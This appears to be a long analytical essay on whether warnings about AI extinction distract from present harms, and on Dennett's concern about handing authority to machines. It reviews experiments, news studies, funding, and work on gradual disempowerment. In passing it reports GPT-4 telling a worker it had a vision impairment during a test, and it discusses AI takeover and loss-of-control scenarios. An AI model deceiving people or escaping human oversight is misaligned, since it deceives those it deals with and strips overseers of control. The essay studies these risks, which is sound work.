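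*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects many other examples of the distraction argument. Timnit Gebru suspects that the people warning of extinction are trying to divert attention from the companies they invest in. But executives have used the argument too. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that present problems with AI deserved people's full attention and that many predictions about its future abilities were speculative. A company that doesn't want new rules for its most advanced models can benefit from calling the danger a distraction.

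Nearly all the evidence concerns warnings about existential risk, which is not quite the same subject as the singularity. Studies of frightening headlines can't show whether hopeful headlines distract people.

### An experiment on public concern

The best test of the claim about public concern is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024, for which they recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part twice.

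In each experiment, three groups read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in people's answers would come from the content and not the writing.

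The researchers measured 19 outcomes across the three experiments, including whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI. They based their main conclusion on three ratings. Participants judged whether AI was capable of causing various harms and benefits, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The existential headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If concern about one risk leaves people with less concern for others, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. The table shows their effect on those ratings.

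| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly more than chance. The single fall, in May, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051). It is the only result here that favours the distraction argument, and it was probably a fluke, since it didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger.

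People also rated immediate harms as much more likely than existential ones. But they rated the two about equal in impact, which is strange if they were comparing the end of humanity with biased software and lost jobs. Perhaps they didn't really imagine extinction, or perhaps a ten-point scale is too small to show the difference.

A more important limit of the experiments is that participants can rate every danger eight out of ten, even though they may have time to write to only one politician or money to support only one campaign. Reading five headlines is also very different from years of news coverage, and none of the three ratings measures what editors, donors or legislators do. Hoes fairly summarises her and Gilardi's findings in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't *automatically*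 come at the expense of present ones.

### Do extinction stories fill the news?

Extinction stories did not take up much of the news up to late 2024, so they could hardly have pushed present harms out of it. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles that described harm from AI, published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model sorted the harms into categories, and one article could fall into several.

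Societal harms, mainly economic damage and deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and legal harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy in 32.9%. Existential risks appeared in 7.2%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned them more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

Environmental harms got only 1.9%. Extinction got nearly four times as much coverage, and campaigners worried about data centres' use of water and electricity could fairly complain about that. But societal harms got 27 times as much as environmental ones, so if any topic is displacing the environment in stories about AI, it is more likely to be jobs or fake videos than extinction.

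Other studies also found that journalists tend to concentrate on the present. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news articles with research papers and found that the news emphasised tangible harms such as misinformation more than the papers did. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles from three leading American newspapers and found that they stressed everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures.

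None of these studies tests displacement directly. That would require showing that coverage of bias or job losses fell when coverage of extinction rose, and that nothing else explained the fall. The 208 newspaper articles come from the year before the boom in generative AI, so they can't show how the warnings of 2023 affected coverage. The larger study ends two years before the warnings of autumn 2026.

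AI stories may also displace stories about subjects unrelated to AI. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that about 10% of all stories mentioned AI and about 2% mentioned climate change. Four researchers had warned in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that making extinction by AI a priority could distract people from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Simon's figures are consistent with that warning, but they don't separate stories about extinction from other AI news, and climate change might have received just as little coverage without the AI stories.

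### Did campaigners lose their funding?

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a December 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. He compared the period before the warnings of spring 2023 with the months after. That spring, campaigners called for a pause in AI development, Hinton left Google, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction.

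Organisations that work on present harms did not lose their grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's research institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

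These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slower loss. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, and nobody knows what these organisations would have received if the warnings had never been published. The foundation that Moskovitz finances also gives heavily to global health, so if it did not fund research on superintelligence, it might spend the money on malaria nets rather than audits of biased software.

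Grunewald also used Google data to estimate whether searches about extinction reduced searches about other subjects, after allowing for general interest in AI. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. There were slight changes, of 0.3 standard deviations each, in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which rose, and in copyright, which fell. Copyright covers much besides AI, and Grunewald admitted that his simple model must have left out other influences on searches. He considered each piece of evidence weak on its own.

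Later research doesn't seem to have tested the claim about grants any more directly. The best conclusion is that the worst fears of 2023 didn't come true within the year.

### What did lawmakers discuss?

Governments kept addressing present harms after the warnings of 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

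The AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023 fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four discussions about risk concerned dangers related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that countries could deal with the other harms through their own laws and existing international talks. This division is reasonable if those laws and talks do address the other harms.

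In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach agrees that the hearings neglected present harms, but blames promises about AI more than fears of it. Executives talked about curing cancer and solving climate change, and senators repeated the claims with fewer qualifications. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about superintelligence, valued human-level AI at no less than $14 quadrillion. Witnesses and senators also described AI as inevitable and as a contest with China, which made attempts to restrain it seem pointless or unpatriotic.

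This suggests that the hopeful side of the singularity may distract lawmakers more than the frightening side. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that companies have made AI's power to transform society central to their sales pitch to investors. Complaints about how companies obtained their data can look petty to people who expect AI to cure cancer soon.

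But Leach looked for themes in what people said and did not measure how much time they spent on each. One of the six hearings was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, so the senators did pay attention to the present. The state committees examined in *Regulating AI* (2026) talked more about benefits than risks. For government services, 83% discussed benefits and 58% discussed risks. They mostly raised familiar risks, such as leaks of private data, excessive reliance on AI and lost jobs.

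Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents authors and other plaintiffs against AI companies, complains in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that science-fiction scenarios are mainly "a vessel for fear" and don't help anyone find realistic policies. By his own count, though, there were 142 American copyright cases over generative AI in September 2026, so the scenarios have not stopped people from suing.

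### What the argument requires

Swoboda and colleagues turned the distraction argument into explicit premises. On their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It helps technology executives dominate debates about policy, in which they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
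4. It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.

A further premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would really distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by downplaying risks. Companies still respond to present harms that embarrass them. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company took the feature offline.

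Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument lacks empirical support. They are right, but their evidence is also mostly a handful of examples, such as Newsom's bills. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer might spend its limited safety budget on removing bias from training data, which could do little to prevent an AI takeover.

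The argument succeeds only if talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms, rather than from sport, celebrities or climate change. It must also draw away more attention than it adds, since concern about one danger of AI can increase concern about others, as the February experiment suggested. And the attention must have been more useful where it was before.

Even if all this were true, it wouldn't show that the risk from superintelligence is small. In 2020, hospitals postponed cancer screening because of Covid-19. The delays harmed patients, but they didn't show that the virus was mild. Suppose a regulator moves ten of its hundred inspectors from biased hiring software to superintelligence. Some job applicants will suffer. Whether the move is a mistake depends on how much good the ten can do in each job, and therefore on how likely a dangerous superintelligence is. Grunewald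 came to think that people should argue about the size of the risks instead, because agreeing on that would leave them little reason to argue about distraction.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) offers a better argument for putting present harms first. It ranks risks by the evidence for them and by how easily people can act on them. It places job losses and concentrated power above a misaligned superintelligence because people can already observe both. It also argues that the intelligence explosion has gone sixty years without empirical support, which at least addresses whether the danger is real. But the paper appeared in December 2025, before METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. People can now observe part of the feedback loop too, although not the takeover.

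### Is an intelligence explosion the wrong thing to discuss?

In November 2026, two essays criticised the debate about superintelligence without claiming that AI is overhyped. In one of them, on whether an intelligence explosion matters, Noah Smith observes that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether companies should slow down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts that these are the right questions.

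His doubt makes sense if, as he expects, AI will look godlike by 2040 with or without an explosion. A law that prevented only a sudden jump would do nothing about equally powerful systems that arrived gradually. Speed still matters, though, because governments would have much less time to prepare if the same change took two years instead of fourteen.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts the disagreement on two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of large organisations. Many AI executives expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics expect the same, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. People in the opposite corner take the obstacles seriously but treat existing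 institutions as fixed, and try to protect them from AI.

The "missing quadrant" is for people who take both seriously. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of an enthusiast who predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic who answers that clinical trials take years. The conversation usually ends there, but Kapoor and colleagues think the two should go on to discuss whether trials could become faster without becoming less safe.

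Kapoor and colleagues argue that the debate neglects preparation. They want societies to become resilient enough to withstand harm from AI even when attempts to make the models safe have failed. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* likewise argues that people have detailed plans for building powerful AI and aligning it with human values but few for preparing society. This complaint is more plausible than the claim that nobody cares about present harms. But Kapoor and colleagues don't measure the neglect, and their essay announces a new research organisation that would help to correct it.

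They don't want people to ignore self-improvement either. Their organisation will test whether AI agents can do open-ended research, and in its first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Arvind Narayanan, one of the three, doubts that an explosion is near, but he has drawn a practical idea for a law from the debate about it. He thinks a closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, is a better target for regulation than superintelligence itself. In his view, people can stay in control as long as the process still depends on them at enough points.

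Narayanan used to accept the argument that talk of a singularity distracts from present harms, but he has since said publicly that he was wrong, about both public opinion and policy. He thinks campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work, despite being unwilling to cooperate.

### Can dismissing the idea be a distraction?

Believers in a singularity also accuse sceptics of distracting people. Yudkowsky has complained that smaller problems derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. If an intelligence explosion is likely, dismissing it distracts people from the greatest danger they face.

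Dan Kagan-Kans makes a political version of the charge in *The left is missing out on AI* (2026). He argues that the American left has persuaded itself that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore, and has ceded the debate about AI's future to the right. He quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who predicts that the left will come to see this as "a generational mistake". OpenAI is building the technology, so Achiam has an interest in people believing that it matters. But the mistake, if it is one, could also hurt the workers the left wants to protect, because a party that insists AI is useless will struggle to explain what should happen when it takes people's jobs.

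In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) writes that if superintelligence is imminent and will quickly transform the world, that is perhaps the most important truth in human history. He also thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the people who believe this as charlatans, because many of them are intelligent and well informed.

The reverse accusation, that present harms distract from superintelligence, has the same weaknesses. Nobody has shown that work on bias or privacy takes money or attention from work on superintelligence, and someone who thinks the danger from superintelligence is negligible has no reason to mind if it does. However, people can compensate the victim of a biased decision and fix the software, while extinction would be permanent. That is a reason to think about the danger before it is certain, but it doesn't show how much attention the danger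 deserves.

The AAAI panel's 2009 advice to reassure the public could prove to be a harmful dismissal. If an intelligence explosion comes soon, governments may have lost time they needed to prepare. If none ever comes, the panel was right to steer people towards more ordinary problems.

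## Was Dennett right that handing authority to machines is the greater danger?

Dennett was right that people can lose control of important decisions without any superintelligence, by handing them to machines one at a time. But he expected the machines to be too stupid for the job. The danger is more serious if they do the job well, because people will find them much harder to refuse. It is also closely connected to an intelligence explosion, which he dismissed, because that too would begin with people handing over a job, in this case AI research.

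### A series of sensible steps

In his 2015 essay for Edge, Dennett wrote that people were about to put civilisation on "auto-pilot". He called the process insidious because each step "makes good local sense". People hand over control one task at a time, without ever deciding to hand over all of it. Nobody with a calculator should do long multiplication on paper. A phone stores train timetables more reliably than its owner can remember them, and satellite navigation can locate most people more accurately than they can themselves. Once a diagnostic program is more reliable than any doctor, a doctor who ignores it gives patients worse care and risks a malpractice suit.

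Dennett saw nothing wrong with this on two conditions. First, people must not overestimate what the machines understand. Some users confided in ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, even though it mostly turned their statements back into questions. People who overrate a system in this way will trust it with work its designers never intended. Second, people must keep their own skills so that they aren't helpless if the machines shut down. Dennett concluded that the real danger came from giving authority to machines that were "basically clueless in almost all regards".

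The second condition can fail even when people meet the first. People aren't deluded about pocket calculators, but hardly anyone now remembers how to work out a square root by hand. The more reliable a machine is, the more sense it makes to use it, and the less its users practise the skill themselves.

Dennett thought people already depended on the internet so heavily that if it crashed, they could destroy society in a few days. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but nearly all the machines were working again within ten days. A failure of the whole internet would be far worse, though Dennett gave no evidence that society would collapse so quickly.

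### Tools and colleagues

Dennett returned to the subject in the last chapter of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). Maden (2024), in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, contrasts AI with older machines such as the tractor, which replaces a farmer's labour but not the farmer's understanding. Dennett wanted people to ridicule software with a human voice and cute mannerisms. He also wanted advertisers to list a program's flaws, as drug companies list side effects, and thought anyone who created an AI that impersonated a human should go to jail.

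In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) explained how a convenience becomes a necessity, or how "Options become obligatory." Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but our primate ancestors ate so much fruit that they lost the ability, and we now have to get the vitamin from food. He proposed licensing the operators of powerful AI systems, much as pharmacists and crane operators are licensed, and requiring candidates to find the weaknesses in a system.

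Dennett thought AI systems should be tools, not colleagues, because a colleague can take responsibility for a decision and a tool can't. He defended this view in a March 2019 debate with Chalmers, and Brockman (2019) published the transcript in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* Dennett and Chalmers agreed that superintelligence was possible but a long way off, and Chalmers didn't expect it within fifty years.

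Chalmers called Dennett's plan "a beautiful vision" but doubted it was realistic. Navigation software only told drivers where to turn until Tesla added a button that let the car follow the directions itself on motorways. Armies and stock traders have even stronger reasons to leave people out, because waiting for human approval would make them slower than rivals who don't wait. Dennett admitted that if such pressures made truly autonomous AI inevitable, "we're in for a very bad future indeed".

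Chalmers has been right about the pressures so far, since Anthropic now leaves a growing share of its research to AI systems with only high-level supervision. Whether these systems are autonomous depends on the definition. Chalmers required only that a system have goals and the power to achieve them, while Dennett thought autonomy was something like free will.

### Counterfeit people

By 2023 Dennett's main fear had changed. In *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay for *The Atlantic*, he warned that AI systems able to pass for human would exploit our fears and anxieties until we accepted "our own subjugation". He argued that democracy depends on voters who know what they are consenting to, and that these systems would confuse them. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and demanding that governments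 outlaw them.

In 2015 Dennett had feared that people would trust machines too much, but by 2023 he feared that people would no longer be able to trust anything, including one another. In Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), he admitted that large language models had surprised him and called himself "an alarmist". He pointed out that software makes accurate copies of itself and changes very fast, which is enough for evolution to begin. He compared it to domestic pigs that have gone wild. Such software needn't be more intelligent than people, but his warning that it could escape human control was much closer to the fear he had mocked in 2015.

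Dennett supported this view with an anecdote about GPT-4, which he said had apparently realised that it was undergoing a safety test, evaded control and tricked a person into solving an online puzzle meant to keep out robots. GPT-4 did tell a worker that it had a vision impairment, but it hadn't evaded anyone's control. The testers had given it the task and helped it use the website. The story had become more frightening as people retold it, like the urban legends to which Dennett had compared the singularity.

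### Did Dennett sign the extinction statement?

Dennett signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact, so a hoax is unlikely.

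Dennett's signature doesn't show that he had come to believe in an intelligence explosion. The one-sentence statement doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction, so a person could sign it because they feared the collapse of trust. Some signatories may not have weighed every word. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who also signed, wrote soon afterwards that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than on the word "extinction".

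In The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024), published about a week after his death, Dennett described the idea of a conscious AI taking over the world and enslaving people, and added "Yawn!" He thought instead that the loss of trust could end civilisation. So he probably still rejected the robot takeover while accepting that AI could cause some kind of catastrophe. But it would have been hard for him to sign a call to make preventing extinction a global priority and still maintain that all such calls were a distraction.

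### Do people trust machines too much?

In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested Dennett's first condition on 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

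The course evidently didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice. However, the experiment had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from doctors missing out on good advice rather than believing bad advice. Errors also appeared in half the cases, which is probably more often than doctors would meet them in ordinary use.

Misplaced trust has also done harm outside experiments. In 2025 American doctors reported on a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He became paranoid, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not tell whether ChatGPT recommended bromide for food or he misunderstood an answer about another use, such as cleaning.

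A much larger disaster involved ordinary accounting software. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, often of theft or false accounting, in cases that relied on a computer system called Horizon. Some of them went to prison. Horizon had faults that could make money appear to be missing, but the courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the accused had little chance of finding any. Misplaced trust was only part of the cause, since people at the Post Office knew about some of the faults and kept defending the system. But Horizon fits Dennett's description of a clueless machine with too much authority better than any recent AI does.

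### Do people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence on the second condition comes from four Polish clinics where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the clinics began using an AI system in some colonoscopies to highlight possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared how well the doctors did in colonoscopies without AI before and after the clinics introduced it.

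Zhou (2025) reviews the study in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In the three months before AI was introduced, 19 doctors, who had each already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the following three months, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true effect could be quite small.

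The study was observational, so something else could have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors may miss more. Zhou adds that the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can make a large difference. The patients also differed, but at least one difference should have raised detection, because the later group contained more men, who are more likely than women to have adenomas.

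The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection fell most in the clinics that had started with the highest rates. They took this as a sign that even skilled doctors are vulnerable. The pattern may partly be chance, because a clinic that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

Three months is also a very short time to forget a skill that most of these doctors had practised for decades, so a change in attention seems more likely. Zhou mentions an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI assistance. According to Scientific American, the Polish researchers think people who rely on such tools may become less motivated and focused. If attention is the cause, doctors could perhaps recover quickly by occasionally working without AI.

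The study also doesn't show that patients would be better off without AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. If AI raises the detection rate by 8 points when it is on, and the habit of using it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off, doctors will find more adenomas overall as long as they use AI in more than about 43% of examinations. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different groups of patients. It is also based only on adenoma detection. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed in the Polish study, and doctors don't yet know how much AI assistance reduces deaths from cancer.

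People who are still learning may have more to lose. In a randomised experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students practised mathematics. Those who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48% better while practising than those who couldn't, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Other students used a chatbot that withheld complete answers and gave hints that teachers had helped to design. They did even better while practising, and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

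Adults showed a similar pattern in an experiment published by Anthropic in January 2026. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn unfamiliar programming tools. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it write the code. The quiz came straight after the lesson, so the experiment didn't measure the effects of years of such work.

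Dennett's second condition therefore looks harder to meet than his first, but neither is hopeless. The experiments' results depend a good deal on how people use the systems, which supports his idea of training and licensing operators, though none of the experiments comes close to measuring a danger to civilisation.

### When the machine is usually right

By late 2026 AI systems had proved famous mathematical conjectures that human experts had failed to prove for decades, so "basically clueless in almost all regards" no longer describes them. Dennett may have begun to change his mind before he died. A summary of his talk in March 2024, published with Schmidt (2024), suggests he didn't want to rule out that language models could one day reach "real understanding".

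The systems are still unreliable and their skills are uneven. A model that can prove a theorem may fail to debug a program. This makes the first condition harder to meet in one way, because people naturally assume that anyone who can do advanced mathematics can also do simpler things.

A machine's competence also weakens the case for keeping a person in charge. Suppose a human reviewer catches 80% of a system's mistakes but wrongly overrules 1% of its correct decisions. If the system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer reduces the total to 29: 20 missed mistakes and 9 bad corrections. If it makes only one mistake in 1,000, the reviewer raises the total to about 10. An employer who looked only at these numbers would remove the reviewer only in the second case.

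Handing authority to the machine could still be unwise if the one remaining mistake is disastrous, or if the system makes the same mistake in every hospital at once. But a warning that the machine doesn't understand what it is doing won't persuade an employer whose own records show that it does better alone.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take Dennett's process of delegation and assume that the machines are good at their work. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future this way, without any sudden jump in AI abilities or any AI system plotting to seize power.

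Their argument starts from the fact that companies and governments need people. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy's income, and consumers account for about 70% of its spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a dictator must keep enough people on his side to staff the police. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence protects ordinary people at least as much as voting does, but is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

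If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, the dependence weakens. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps its generals in charge of every weapon may fear losing a war. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that are funded by oil and can ignore their people.

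Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may struggle to stop the process even if they notice it, because attempts to fix one part can make another worse. If workers lose their wages, for example, a government can tax AI companies and give everyone an income. But citizens whose taxes once supported the state would then depend on it for their food, which would give the state power over them. The early signs could also be misleading, since in one simple model wages rise for a while before they collapse.

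The table compares this with the two dangers that Dennett set against each other.

| | Takeover after an intelligence explosion | Dennett's danger in 2015 | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How able are the machines? | Far more able than people | Much less able than people think | Better than people at most work |
| How do people lose control? | Machines seize it | People give it away | People give it away |
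| Would it help to know the machines' true abilities? | Only if people act in time | Yes, a great deal | Not much, because the machines really are better |

Gradual disempowerment combines the powerful machines of the first column with the willing surrender of authority in the second. Dennett's remedies work best in the second column, where the trouble comes from false beliefs. A label that lists a program's flaws won't help much if the program still has fewer flaws than the person it replaces.

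Automating AI research connects the two dangers even more directly. A laboratory might let AI write its code, then run its experiments, then choose which experiments to run, and each step would make sense on its own. If people eventually have no part in the research and progress speeds up, the result is an intelligence explosion. Delegating to machines could therefore cause a singularity, the prospect that Dennett thought was distracting people from the danger of delegation.

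People could hand too much authority to machines with or without an intelligence explosion, so delegation is a danger in a wider range of futures. An explosion would leave them much less time to notice the mistake and reverse it. Dennett made a good case that delegation was the nearer danger, but he never compared how likely the two dangers were or how much harm each would do.

### How convincing is the slow version?

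*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a chip shortage or a popular revolt against automation could interrupt it. Chalmers set such events aside as "defeaters" when he argued for a singularity, but they are harder to set aside in the case of gradual disempowerment, because a process that takes decades gives people far more opportunities to intervene.

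The comparison with oil states is suggestive but inconclusive. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, and its citizens still work and pay taxes. Countries that already have strong institutions may resist the pressure for a long time, but none has yet had to do so when it no longer needed its people's labour.

Another objection is that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earned most of the income, it would go to shareholders, who could vote to replace a company's AI managers. On this view, the danger is a small group of very rich people, which is a more familiar problem. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for any owner to supervise. Yet people often delegate things they can't supervise in detail without losing control of their lives, as when patients let surgeons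 operate on them or savers let fund managers invest their pensions.

They can do this because they can usually change their minds and because other surgeons and fund managers are available. Delegation is much more dangerous when nobody can reverse it. A hospital can switch off a diagnostic program tomorrow if its doctors still know how to diagnose patients, but a company can't easily stop using AI to write its software once no employee understands the code.
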